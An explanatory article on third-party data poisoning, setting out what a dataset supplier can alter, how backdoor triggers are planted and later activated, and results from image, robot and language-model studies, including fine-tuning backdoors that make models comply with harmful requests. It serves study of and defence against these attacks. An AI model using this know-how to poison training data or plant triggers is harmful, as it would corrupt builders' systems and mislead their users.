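# Third-party data poisoning: what a dataset supplier can tamper with, and what backdoor tests built on that setting show

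## What does it mean for a dataset supplier to poison a model?

Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data to change how a machine-learning model behaves after training. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models.

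In third-party data poisoning, someone tampers with data at an outside source before the model's builders receive it. Builders use outside data mostly because making their own is expensive. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) points out that not every organisation can afford to gather and label its own data, and *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) says that builders who rely on outside data lose control over training. Ordinary computer security uses firewalls and passwords to keep outsiders out, but people who assemble datasets "often invite the outside world in" (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, 2020).

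Researchers who study this kind of tampering use the setting as a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and what the defender can see and do. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this setting "a common threat scenario" in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*.

The supplier is the outside party that provides the training data and may have tampered with it. The builder trains a model on that data, tests the model and puts it to use. After handing over the data, the supplier has no further control over training. Once the model is running, its inputs could come from an ordinary customer, an accomplice of the supplier, or the supplier.

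A supplier can be a firm that collects or labels data for the victim, or someone who puts altered images online and waits for a builder to collect them. The threat model in *3S-Attack* (2025), a paper on triggers that are hard to see, covers both. The firm has more control over what ends up in the dataset. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) distinguishes the model's trainer from its eventual user, but allows that the two can count as one defender. Here, "the builder" means both.

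### Five hundred altered photographs

Suppose a builder wants software that sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as birds and trucks. The supplier starts with 50,000 photographs, 5,000 per class, each with a label, the name of the class it belongs to. A photograph together with its label makes one training example. Before delivery the supplier alters 500 of these examples: it takes photographs of things other than birds, puts a small white square in the corner of each, and changes the label to "bird". These 500 are the poisoned examples. As a share of all training examples they give the poisoning rate, here 500 / 50,000 = 1%. (Other alterations are possible, including some that leave every label correct.)

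These numbers are close to what researchers use. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, as having 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. The benchmark *BackdoorBench* (2024), which tests 12 attacks against 16 defences, uses five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, including 1%. The supplier probably needs fewer than 500 altered images, since 75, or 0.15% of the CIFAR-10 training set, were enough in an experiment in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019).

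The builder now trains a classifier, a function that takes an input and returns a label. Usually it computes a score for every class and returns the class with the highest score. The scores depend on a large collection of adjustable numbers, the parameters, written θ. Training is a search for values of θ that make the classifier's answers fit the labels. The measure of misfit is the loss, a number for each example that is small when the scores favour the example's label and large when they favour something else. Guo and colleagues write the search over a poisoned dataset as below, here with the numbers of the example filled in:

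$$\theta_{\text{poisoned}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{49500} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \sum_{j=1}^{500} L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_j),\, \tilde{y}_j\big)\right)$$

Here x and y are an untouched photograph and its label, the same letters with a tilde are a poisoned photograph and its label, f gives the scores, and L is the loss. The formula puts the untouched and poisoned examples in separate sums, but the builder doesn't know which examples the supplier altered. The builder's code adds up 50,000 losses from a single list, with the same loss function it would use on unaltered data. One way to reduce the total is to find parameters that classify photographs with a white square as "bird", so the supplier gets this result without access to the code.

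The 1% is an average over the whole dataset, and the poisoned examples are not spread evenly across classes. Guo and colleagues define a separate poisoning rate for each class. The class "bird" now holds 5,000 real birds and 500 poisoned images labeled as birds, so the rate within that class is 500 / 5,500, or about 9%. Someone who checked only the images labeled "bird" would find about one poisoned image in every eleven, compared with about one in a hundred when sampling from the whole dataset.

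The builder then tests the model on a held-out test set of labelled photographs that were not used in training. Say there are 10,000 of them, 1,000 per class, and none has a white square. An input without the trigger is a clean input, and the share of clean test inputs that the model classifies correctly is its clean accuracy. If the model gets 9,300 of the 10,000 right, its clean accuracy is 93%. Guo and colleagues assume that the defender's test set is untampered, as does most of the literature. This may not hold if the builder takes the test set from the supplier's data.

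The white square is a trigger, the input feature that activates a backdoor. The backdoor is the learned behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present, in this case answering "bird". To measure it, a tester adds the square to each of the 9,000 test photographs that do not show birds and counts how many the model classifies as birds. If the count is 8,910, the attack success rate is 99%. Photographs of real birds are left out because the model should classify them as birds even without the square. It also helps to run the same triggered photographs through a model trained on clean data, since some would be misclassified as birds even without the backdoor.

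A supplier wants both accuracy on clean inputs and the attack success rate to be high. Guo and colleagues say the poisoned model should do about as well on clean inputs as a model trained on clean data. The builder can measure clean accuracy on a test set, but can't compute the attack success rate without knowing the trigger. Published experiments can report both figures because the same researchers act as supplier and builder. *BadNets* (2017), which introduced this type of attack, tested 90 versions of an attack on handwritten digit recognition with a single-pixel trigger. The error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of the unpoisoned network, and in some cases slightly below it, so a builder would probably notice little.

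### Backdoors and other kinds of poisoning

A supplier might attempt something cruder than a backdoor and try to make the model perform badly overall. Cinà and colleagues call this indiscriminate poisoning. NIST classifies it as an availability attack because it aims to make the system useless to the people who depend on it. The simplest version changes labels at random and leaves the photographs unchanged.

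*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) tests mislabeling and a backdoor attack under the same protocol, using 8,000 training images of handwritten digits and 8,000 of clothing. The backdoor's trigger was a small white square in the corner of the image. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, had 90.05% accuracy on clean digits before tampering. Accuracy fell to 83.00% when a fifth of the training labels were wrong. When a fifth of the training images instead carried the square and a false label, accuracy on clean digits was 89.80%, and the model assigned 98.84% of test images with the square to the attacker's chosen class.

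NIST says that ordinary performance measures usually expose indiscriminate poisoning. The logistic-regression result fits that view, but the same experiment's result for a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, fits less well. The forest's accuracy fell only from 94.75% to 94.00% with a fifth of the digit labels wrong. It is perhaps more accurate to say that the poisoning failed there than that it went unnoticed, because the supplier wanted a bad model and didn't get one. The study is also small, with 2,000 test images, so a difference of 0.05 percentage points is a single image. Its lowest poisoning rate is 5%, five times that of the running example.

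Targeted poisoning has a narrower aim. The supplier picks a particular input in advance, such as one photograph of a truck, and tampers with the training data so that the model will misclassify the unaltered photograph. Goldblum and colleagues give the example of an attack on speech recognition that changes how the system recognizes one person saying one digit. An ordinary test set is unlikely to reveal such an attack, since the chosen input probably isn't in it.

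A backdoor, by contrast, can be reused on any photograph that has the white square, but somebody has to add the square. This is why Goldblum and colleagues separate attacks that tamper only with training from attacks that tamper with both training and test inputs, and why NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both. NIST's description is a little too strong, because Li and colleagues describe semantic backdoors, whose trigger already occurs in pictures, such as a car with racing stripes. An unaltered photograph of a striped car sets off the backdoor, whoever submits it.

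The word "targeted" causes some confusion. Khan and Abusaqer use it for backdoors, because the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model gives. Cinà and colleagues reserve it for poisoning in which the attacker chooses which input the model gets wrong. The narrower use is better because it distinguishes two attacks that require different things of the attacker at test time.

### Who controls what

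A poisoned dataset is only one way a backdoor can get into a model. Li and colleagues describe three situations, which differ in what the victim takes from an untrusted party, and record who controls four parts of the process in each. Two of these parts are the training schedule, which is how training is run, and the inference pipeline, which is everything done to an input to produce the deployed model's answer, including any pre-processing.

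| What the victim takes from a third party | Training set | Training schedule | Model | Inference pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Attacker and defender | Defender | Defender | Defender |
| Training platform | Attacker | Attacker | Defender | Defender |
| Finished model | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker; defender in part | Defender |

With a third-party dataset, the attacker controls only the training set, while the defender can control all four. The attacker and defender both appear in the first cell because the supplier changes the data before delivery and the defender can clean it or throw it out afterwards. With a finished model, the defender can modify the model if they have its files, but not if they can only send queries to somebody else's server.

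The "Model" column refers to the model's structure for a dishonest training platform and to its finished parameters for the defender. Li and colleagues say the platform does not control the model because the customer would notice a changed structure, even though the platform produces the parameters, including the backdoor hidden in them. They say the defender does control the model, meaning that the customer can modify the trained network once the platform returns it.

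What each party knows is also separate from what it controls. Zhu and colleagues give the builder full control of training, but the builder doesn't know whether the dataset is poisoned, knows nothing about the backdoor, and has no additional examples to compare against. Their supplier knows only the dataset, not the model's structure or the loss function. Guo and colleagues allow that someone who supplies data without running the training may still know the network's structure, the loss function and the training settings. Tests described as using a "third-party dataset" can therefore assume suppliers with rather different knowledge.

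Papers differ on which row the original attack, *BadNets*, belongs to. Li and colleagues describe it as the release of a poisoned dataset to victims who then train their own models. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* describes it as focused on an adversary who trains the model, and gives this as the reason the original experiments did not look closely at how many poisoned examples an attack needs. The images are altered in the same way on both readings, but an adversary who trains the model has greater access, which makes further attacks possible.

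### From photographs to text

The setting applies to each stage of a language model's training, with some adjustment. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, so the text that comes next serves as the label. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, used poisoned documents that began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The trained models wrote normally until the phrase appeared, then produced gibberish.

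Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on selected examples, often prompts paired with responses. The prompt corresponds to the photograph and the response to the label. In the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, each poisoned example paired a harmful request containing the trigger with a response that complied.

The measurements also need adjusting, because a prompt has many acceptable continuations rather than one correct label, as a photograph does. In an experiment where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, Souly and colleagues defined clean accuracy as the share of outputs without the trigger in which the model did not switch. A model could score 100% on this measure even if its English had become much worse, so the measure shows less about how well the model works without the trigger than clean accuracy does for photographs.

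Pre-training data comes largely from the public web, so anyone who publishes there can be a supplier. Fine-tuning data looks more like the photograph case. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) considers a third party who contributes fine-tuning examples but has no access to the model. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), the attacker poses as a data provider and supplies trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an AI agent carrying out tasks. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from external contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but they add that researchers have studied how practical this would be less well than they have studied tampering with the web.

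## What can the supplier change, and what is out of reach?

A training example has an input and a label, and a supplier can alter the input, the label or both. It can also add examples or leave some out. These changes look different to a reviewer who checks the data for the builder before training. The supplier is a data-only attacker, meaning it can change the training data but not the model, the training procedure or the deployed system. A training-control attacker can also change the loss, the schedule, the code or the finished parameters.

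### Changing the input and the label together

The supplier in the running example put a white square on photographs of things other than birds and changed their labels to "bird". This is dirty-label poisoning. A reviewer who opens one of these files could easily miss the small square in the corner, but would probably notice that, say, a truck is labeled "bird".

The reviewer's chance of seeing a poisoned photograph depends on where they look. A random sample of 100 photographs from the whole dataset has about a 63% chance of including at least one, while a sample of 100 from the bird class almost certainly includes one. A reviewer who finds one may still attribute it to careless labelling, since datasets that nobody has tampered with also contain mistakes.

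The 2017 *BadNets* experiments tested data poisoning on 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed-limit and warning signs). The researchers added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to some stop signs and relabelled those signs as speed limits. The network trained on this data classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the unpoisoned network. The paper gives no poisoning rate for this experiment, but it reports that a similar attack on handwritten digits succeeded when 10% of the training images carried the trigger.

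Accuracy changed more in one class than it did on average. On clean speed-limit signs, it fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% when the trigger was a small picture of a bomb. To notice this drop, a builder would need to know how a clean model scores on speed-limit signs, and a builder who has only the supplier's data can't train one.

The threat model in *BadNets* lets the attacker control much more than the training data. In one scenario, a user sends a network design to an outside trainer, who returns the trained parameters. The user accepts them if accuracy on held-out data is high enough. In the other, the user downloads a trained model and adapts it to a new task. The attacker may poison the training data, change the settings of the learning algorithm, or write the parameters by hand. The paper is about outsourced training and reused models, although Li and colleagues describe its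 setting as the release of a poisoned dataset.

In some of the digit runs, the researchers had to change the step size (how far each update moves the parameters) and the batch size (how many examples go into each update) before training would converge. A dishonest trainer can change these settings, but a supplier who delivered the same images would have to hope that the builder chose suitable ones. Those runs therefore don't show that the poisoned data would have been enough by itself.

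Later that year, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, described an attacker who can tamper only with data. This attacker doesn't know the model's architecture, has never seen the existing training data, and can add only a small number of examples. They had in mind an insider or an intruder in the builder's data-collection team, not an outside supplier. But a supplier has no more access to training than the insider and usually controls more of the data, so the results probably carry over.

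Their experiments used about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. In one, they took 115 photographs of faces, blended a pattern of random noise into each at 20% strength, and labelled them all with the name of one person, for a poisoning rate of about 0.02%. The trained face-recognition model had 97.82% accuracy on clean images, against 97.83% without poisoning, and it identified 97.43% of the faces with the pattern as the chosen person. This attack success rate depended on raising the pattern to 50% strength at test time. With 20% in both training and testing, the rate was 53.74%.

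A reviewer would find the noise hard to see but could tell that the faces belong to other people. The average person in this dataset had roughly 470 images. If the chosen person had that many, the 115 additions would make up about a fifth of the images under their name.

### Changing only the input

In clean-label poisoning, the supplier adds its trigger to photographs of real birds and leaves their labels unchanged, so a reviewer who checks every label will find them all correct. The reviewer might still notice a white square, so researchers tend to use fainter patterns that cover the whole image. Comparing the images with the originals would reveal the change, but the supplier may be the only one who has the originals.

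The attack is less effective when the supplier adds the trigger only to correctly labelled images. If a picture of a truck has the trigger square on it and is labelled "bird", the square is the only thing in the picture that accounts for the label, so training strongly pushes the model to learn it. When the picture shows a real bird, the model can fit the label from the beak and feathers without using the square.

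Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Wicked Oddities*, tried to get around this by poisoning only atypical members of the class. If a photograph of a bird looks little like the other birds, the usual features help less and the model relies more on the trigger. They also limited the supplier to a single class, with no knowledge of the other classes or the victim's model. This could happen if someone building a plant classifier got each species from the region where it grows, or if someone building a face-recognition system asked each person for their own photographs.

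In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the supplier added a faint wave pattern to 1,000 images, which made up a fifth of its class and 2% of the whole dataset. When it chose the images at random, the attack success rate against ResNet18, a common image network, was 78.45%. When it used a publicly available pretrained network to find atypical images, the rate rose to as much as 90.49%. Clean accuracy was 94.34% with the selected images and 94.59% with the random ones, so selection did little extra harm. Both models were trained on poisoned data, however, so the comparison doesn't measure how poisoning itself affects clean accuracy.

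The attack was much less successful on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. Poisoning a fifth of the target class changed 0.76% of the dataset, and no combination of trigger and selection method achieved a success rate above 58.88%. With a small patch as the trigger, the highest rate was 21.33%. Nguyen and colleagues call their setting a serious threat, which seems fair for CIFAR-10, but the GTSRB results suggest that a supplier of one class can't count on the attack working.

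In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked on the trigger instead of the choice of images. They looked for a faint pattern that would stand out as much as possible from the natural variation between photographs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so they arrived at a pattern that alternates between lighter and darker at every pixel. The supplier can design it without any training images, knowing only that the builder's task involves natural images. They showed mathematically that the pattern stands out under a simplified model of photographs, but this doesn't establish that a neural network will learn to use it, which they tested separately.

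On CIFAR-10, they altered 20 of the 50,000 training images (0.04%), changing each colour value by at most 10 levels out of 255. The attack success rate was 95.72%, averaged over five runs. Clean accuracy was 94.55%, slightly above the 94.14% of an unpoisoned model. The unpoisoned model assigned 5.20% of the triggered images to the target class, so nearly all of the effect came from the poisoning. Under the same limits, the wave pattern had a success rate of 0.36%. Nguyen and colleagues had used fifty times as many images, so the low rate doesn't contradict their result.

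A low poisoning rate can still mean that the supplier has to alter a large part of one class. For a set of 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Yang and colleagues altered 520 images by up to 16 levels. These were 0.4% of the dataset but 40% of the 1,300 images in the target class. The attack success rate was 83.76%, and clean accuracy was 69.94%, compared with 70.34% for an unpoisoned model. A reviewer who opened that class would see many altered photographs, each with a correct label and a faint texture.

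### Changing only the label

Some builders have plenty of photographs but no labels, so they pay an outside firm to label them. The builder keeps the photographs, so a dishonest firm can alter only the labels it sends back. This is called label-only poisoning, and the backdoors it can create are sometimes called *clean-image backdoors*.

Since the firm can't add a trigger to the training images, it has to use something that some of them already contain. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) gives the example of cloudy weather. If every photograph taken on a cloudy day has the same label, a model may learn to give that label whenever a photograph shows a cloudy sky.

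The experiments used a feature that no person would recognise, a weighted sum of the pixel values in a three-by-three square in the corner of the image. The researchers labelled the 5% of CIFAR-10 training images with the highest sums (2,500 images) as "frog", then trained a ResNet20 network. At the point in training where clean accuracy was highest, the network classified 89.9% of the non-frog test images that naturally had the feature as frogs. When the researchers slightly edited other images to give them the feature, the rate was 48.2%. Both rates had started at about 10%. The paper plots clean accuracy without stating a figure, and describes the drop from using more false labels as "quite slight".

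A reviewer would see unaltered photographs, some with the wrong label. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* argues that defenders would find these extremely hard to notice because the mislabelled images come from a fairly random mix of classes. This seems optimistic, because the false labels all name the same class. If the feature is equally common in every class, the images labelled "frog" would include 5,000 real frogs and about 2,250 images of other things, so 31% of them would be mislabelled. A reviewer who looked through that class would notice quickly, but one who sampled from the whole dataset would find an error rate of about 4.5% and might attribute it to ordinary carelessness.

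The edited images are also less successful, activating this backdoor about half the time, which limits how the attacker can use it. The attacker does better by finding photographs that already have the feature. With the running example's white square, by contrast, anyone who can edit a photograph can activate the backdoor.

### Adding examples or leaving them out

A supplier can also leave the existing examples alone and add new ones. In the smallest experiment by Chen and colleagues, the attacker took one photograph of a person, made five slightly noisy versions of it, and added them under somebody else's name. Five images in about 600,000 is a poisoning rate of roughly 0.0008%. They repeated the experiment ten times, and the attack success rate was always 100%. Clean accuracy ranged from 97.50% to 97.85%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning.

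Those five images created a narrow backdoor. The trigger was the photograph itself, so the attacker tested the model with that photograph and further noisy versions of it. This is close to targeted poisoning of a single chosen input. The noise pattern in the other experiment worked on many different faces but needed 115 images.

A reviewer might find five almost identical pictures of the wrong person if they happened to look under the right name or searched for near-duplicates. Counting the images for each person wouldn't help much because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the counts were already very uneven before any poisoning.

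In its digit experiments, *BadNets* also added relabeled copies of some of the original images, with the trigger on each copy. A reviewer could therefore find two versions of the same digit with different labels. If a supplier replaces the original instead, the dataset contains no such pair.

Leaving examples out is harder to detect, because a reviewer can't inspect a file that isn't there and could notice only that a class is unusually small or that some kind of photograph is missing. Neither *BadNets* nor Chen and colleagues tested this, but the label-only attack suggests it could help a supplier. An image that has the trigger feature but keeps its true label weakens the backdoor, because it teaches the model that the feature doesn't determine the answer. The labelling firm can prevent this only by giving the image a false label, but someone who also supplies the photographs could omit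 it without adding a false label. A supplier could also remove some ordinary bird photographs to keep the class at its expected size after adding poisoned ones. These are inferences from how training works, and it would take an experiment to show how much difference withholding makes.

### What stays with the builder

The supplier cannot control the choices the builder makes after the data arrives, and several of them affect whether the poisoning works. The builder chooses the architecture (the type and arrangement of the network's layers), the loss, and the optimiser (the rule that updates the parameters). It also chooses the random seed, which fixes the starting parameters and the order of the examples, and the augmentation, the random changes such as cropping or flipping that many builders apply to images during training. The builder can filter the data before using it and decides how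 to deploy the finished model.

In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the attack success rate varied widely with the network's architecture. With 20 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, it was 98.83% for DenseNet-121 and 35.77% for ViT-Small. ViT-Small is a transformer, a type of network that they suggest needs more data to learn from scratch, and its clean accuracy was also lower, at 83.81%. A supplier who doesn't know which network the builder will use can't tell which of these results to expect.

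The same kind of poisoned data can work better or worse for the supplier when the builder starts from an existing model instead of training from scratch. Chen and colleagues tested a builder who retrains only the last layer of a face-recognition network that someone else trained on clean data. When the trigger was a faint picture of Hello Kitty, 230 poisoned images gave a 95.70% success rate against a network trained from scratch, while 1,154 gave 92.70% against the retrained network. With the noise pattern, retraining made the attack easier, and 11 images were enough for 99.86%.

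Zhu and colleagues exclude from their study attacks that refine the poisoned examples while the victim's model is training, because the attacker would need control of the training process. These attacks often add terms to the loss or train a trigger generator alongside the model.

Augmentation is a particular problem for a trigger that depends on a few pixels. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* warns that complicated augmentation may severely disrupt its trigger. This makes sense for a feature in a three-by-three corner, since cropping can remove the corner and flipping can move it to the other side. The supplier may know that builders often crop and flip images, but it can't control whether this builder does.

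Training is partly random, so the seed affects the result. Researchers can repeat an experiment and report the average, as Yang and colleagues did over five runs. A supplier has to accept whatever the builder's run produces, and can't change the seed or train for longer if the backdoor comes out weak.

A dataset supplier also can't edit the trained model, as a model's publisher can, and one experiment in *BadNets* depends on such edits. The researchers found groups of neurons in a US traffic-sign network that responded only to the trigger. They multiplied the weights leading into those neurons, then retrained part of the network on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. Without the multiplication, the Swedish network had 61.6% accuracy on images with the trigger. Multiplying the weights by 20 strengthened the backdoor, lowering that accuracy to 45.1%, but it also lowered accuracy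 on clean images from 74.9% to 68.3%.

After training, the builder can set a minimum probability for accepting the model's answer, and the supplier can no longer adjust its data to suit. Chen and colleagues' face-recognition system accepted a match only when the model gave it a probability above 0.85, and otherwise returned "not sure". It would have rejected the attacker's match if the poisoned model had only slightly preferred it.

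### Control and knowledge

A supplier can know a lot about the data and control little of it, or the reverse. The dishonest labelling firm sees every photograph in the dataset, which it must do to rank them, but it can't alter any of them. Chen and colleagues describe an insider who has seen none of the existing training data but can add examples with any image and any label.

A supplier can often make up for missing knowledge by guessing. Nguyen and colleagues assumed that the supplier of one class couldn't see the builder's model or the other classes. The supplier instead trained a stand-in model on its own class and unrelated public images, and used it to choose which of its images to poison. The stand-in had a different architecture from VGG19, one of the networks they attacked, but choosing images with it still raised the success rate of the wave pattern on CIFAR-10 from 45.54% to 72.35%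 when the supplier poisoned a tenth of its class. Guessing can't make up for missing control, because a supplier who correctly guesses which optimiser the builder uses still can't change it.

Zhu and colleagues propose a training method meant to keep backdoors out of the finished model, and they also consider an attacker who knows that the builder uses it. A supplier with this knowledge has no additional control, but it can design its poisoned examples with the defence in mind.

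Papers that refer to third-party data make different assumptions about all of this. *Mellivora Capensis* (Pu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), another example, presents MeCa, a defence for a model trainer who gets data from an outside provider. The table compares the assumptions in four papers. In it, a "trusted set" is a small collection of examples that the defender knows to be clean.

| Paper | Share of the data the attacker controls | What the attacker knows about the model | Can the attacker change labels? | What the defender holds |
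|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | All of it | Neither the architecture nor the loss | Yes | Full control of training; no extra examples; doesn't know whether the data is poisoned |
| Pu and colleagues | The provider's dataset, of which it poisons a fraction | No access to the architecture or parameters | Yes | Choice of architecture, algorithm and settings; no trusted set; doesn't know the poisoning rate |
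| Nguyen and colleagues | One class | Nothing about the architecture or training | No | Data for the other classes from other suppliers; the threat model mentions no trusted set |
| Yang and colleagues | A limited number of examples, all from the target class | Only that the task is to classify natural images | No | Control of training; data from several sources; the threat model mentions no trusted set |

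In all four papers, the attacker has no access to the training run. The papers differ most on labels and on how much of the data the attacker controls, depending on whether they propose a defence or an attack. Zhu and colleagues and Pu and colleagues propose defences, so they assume a powerful supplier and a builder without a trusted dataset. Nguyen and colleagues and Yang and colleagues propose attacks, so they assume a much weaker supplier. Each group makes its own task harder, which is a sensible way to test a new method.

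The term "third-party data" is too vague to show which results apply to a particular builder. If a supplier provides only photographs of birds and has to keep their labels correct, an experiment in which the attacker relabels trucks doesn't show what that supplier could do. A builder with no trusted set can't use a defence that requires one. Data from other suppliers is only a partial substitute. In the setting of Nguyen and colleagues, the builder may have clean photographs of every other class, but all its bird photographs come from the supplier who poisoned them.

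## If the supplier cannot touch the model after training, how is the backdoor used?

A supplier with no access after delivery can't edit the model, but somebody still has to submit a photograph with the white square to trigger the backdoor in the running example. "No access afterwards" could mean that the attacker can't change the system or, more strictly, that the attacker can't influence its inputs. In papers on backdoors, it usually means only that the attacker can't change the system. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021), for example, describes an attacker who poisons the training data and later inserts the trigger.

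Researchers often add the trigger to the test images themselves, as Khan and Abusaqer did, which measures only part of what an attacker needs:

$$P(\text{attack works}) = P(\text{trigger reaches model}) \times P(\text{attacker's answer} \mid \text{trigger reaches model})$$

The attack success rate, 99% in the running example, estimates the last factor. If the builder's software crops the corner off half of all photographs, an attacker who submits one photograph succeeds only about half the time.

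An attacker who hides the trigger from the builder during training still has to add it to the model's input later. In the hidden trigger backdoor, which Schwarzschild and colleagues retested, the poisoned training images contain no visible patch, but the attacker must paste the patch onto the photograph given to the finished model.

### Submitting a file

The attacker can use the system like any other customer. If the builder runs a website that sorts photographs, the attacker adds the white square to a picture and uploads it. The attacker needs an account and knowledge of the trigger, and the file has to reach the model more or less unchanged. Models that examine programs are especially vulnerable, because the attacker may have written the program being examined. Goldblum and colleagues describe a trigger for such models made of dead code, which never runs and so doesn't change how the program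 works.

This method doesn't work if the attacker can't edit the input. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails but can't add a trigger to them because the competitor writes them.

Some triggers also don't work on a system that takes its input from a camera. Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022), in *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, argue that attackers can't activate backdoors that need precise changes across the whole image, because the sensors in the systems most worth attacking can't add such changes. This seems right for cameras. For example, the checkerboard pattern of Yang and colleagues alternates at every pixel and would probably blur if printed and photographed. But the argument doesn't apply to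 a website that accepts uploads, where the attacker can set every pixel.

### Putting an object in view

The trigger can also be an object. The attacker then needs no account and no access to any file, but somebody has to wear the object or put it in front of the camera. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested seven objects as triggers for face recognition, using 3,205 images of ten volunteers. They found that these attacks can be highly successful if the attacker configures them carefully to account for the limits of physical objects.

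*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) tested an object trigger on a robot arm. The training data for each of four tasks contained 200 clean demonstrations and 2 poisoned ones (about 1%). The trigger was an extra blue cup, and the attacker wanted the robot to put this cup on a white plate instead of doing its assigned task. The robot put the cup on the plate in 46 of 80 trials (57.5%) and failed at the assigned task in 72. The 72 failures are hard to interpret, since the robot completed only 48 of 80 tasks when the cup was absent, and an extra object might distract an unpoisoned robot too. The 46 placements are better evidence that the backdoor worked, because a robot is unlikely to put an unrequested cup on a plate by accident.

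The attacker may not have to place the object very precisely. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026), a survey, reports that backdoors in robots can still work when the object is not where it was in the training data. The object may not have to stay there for long either. Goldblum and colleagues point out that an attacker would like the bad behaviour to continue after the trigger disappears, because a brief trigger is harder to notice. Size is more of a problem, because larger digital patches worked better in tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues but are also easier to see.

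A builder can block some triggers by controlling what gets in front of the camera. The University of Maryland's *Poison Frogs! Targeted Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), a web page about the work of Shafahi and colleagues, notes that staff at a security gate can ask people to take off hats and sunglasses. This would defeat triggers such as the green sunglasses and red hat in Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*. At an unstaffed gate, the builder would need to know which object to look for. Raj and colleagues developed a method whose top five guesses included the correct trigger 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a simple brute-force search.

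Even if a factory locks the area around a robot, an employee or a delivery could still bring the trigger object in. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) studied triggers outside the part of the workspace that the task uses. Its countermeasure checks those regions of the camera image while the robot is working and cleans suspicious ones before the model acts on them. This keeps the trigger from reaching the model but doesn't remove the backdoor.

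Some attacks on robots don't need an object as the trigger. In *State Backdoor* (2026), the trigger is a subtle change in the robot's starting state. An observer would find this change hard to see, but the attacker needs a way to influence how the robot starts, which could be harder than leaving a cup on a table. An operator who always resets the robot to the same starting state would probably prevent the attack.

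### Letting innocent users supply the trigger

The attacker needs no access at run time if ordinary inputs already contain the trigger. The racing stripes in the first section are one example, and the supplier of false labels in the previous section also relied on features already in the photographs. With text, the trigger could be a topic. Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice whenever a question names a particular company. Customers who ask about the company will activate the backdoor themselves, and the attacker doesn't have to know who they are.

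Robots can meet such triggers in ordinary use. In *FlowHijack* (2026), one kind of trigger is the state of an object in the robot's surroundings. The poisoned demonstrations are those in which the object was already in that state, so an innocent user could activate the backdoor by leaving the object that way. *StepTrigger* (2026) uses the contact state of a legged robot as its trigger and says that backdoors "may be activated by otherwise benign inputs". Goldblum and colleagues describe a backdoor in a traffic-control system that causes congestion when a certain traffic pattern occurs. An attacker could wait for the pattern or, with enough cars, create it.

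The attacker gives up control over when the backdoor acts and whom it affects. A common trigger is also more likely to appear in the builder's test set. If one photograph in 1,000 contains the trigger, a test set of 10,000 will have about ten, and the errors will lower measured accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, which the builder is unlikely to notice. If one in 20 contains it, about 500 test photographs will have it, and accuracy could fall by as much as 5 points. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has to choose a fairly rare trigger or hope that the builder's test set differs from the inputs customers send.

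Once the system is running, builders have few ways to prevent users from triggering the backdoor by accident. A classifier used only on plant photos will never be given a car with racing stripes, but a general chatbot can't refuse every question that names a company. Checking who submitted the input doesn't help, because the user is legitimate and means no harm.

### Text that a language model reads

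Many language models read text that neither the builder nor the user wrote, such as web pages, emails and documents. An attacker can put a trigger phrase in such text and wait for the model to read it. The attacker must be able to publish a page or send a message, and must have some reason to expect that the model will open it. The attacker doesn't need an account on the system, and the user may never see the phrase.

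Goldblum and colleagues describe a machine translation example in which a trigger phrase in the surrounding text changes how the model translates another phrase. Someone who asks for a translation of a stranger's document could activate this backdoor without knowing it. The example shows that surrounding text can activate a backdoor, but not how often an attacker could get a model to read a planted page.

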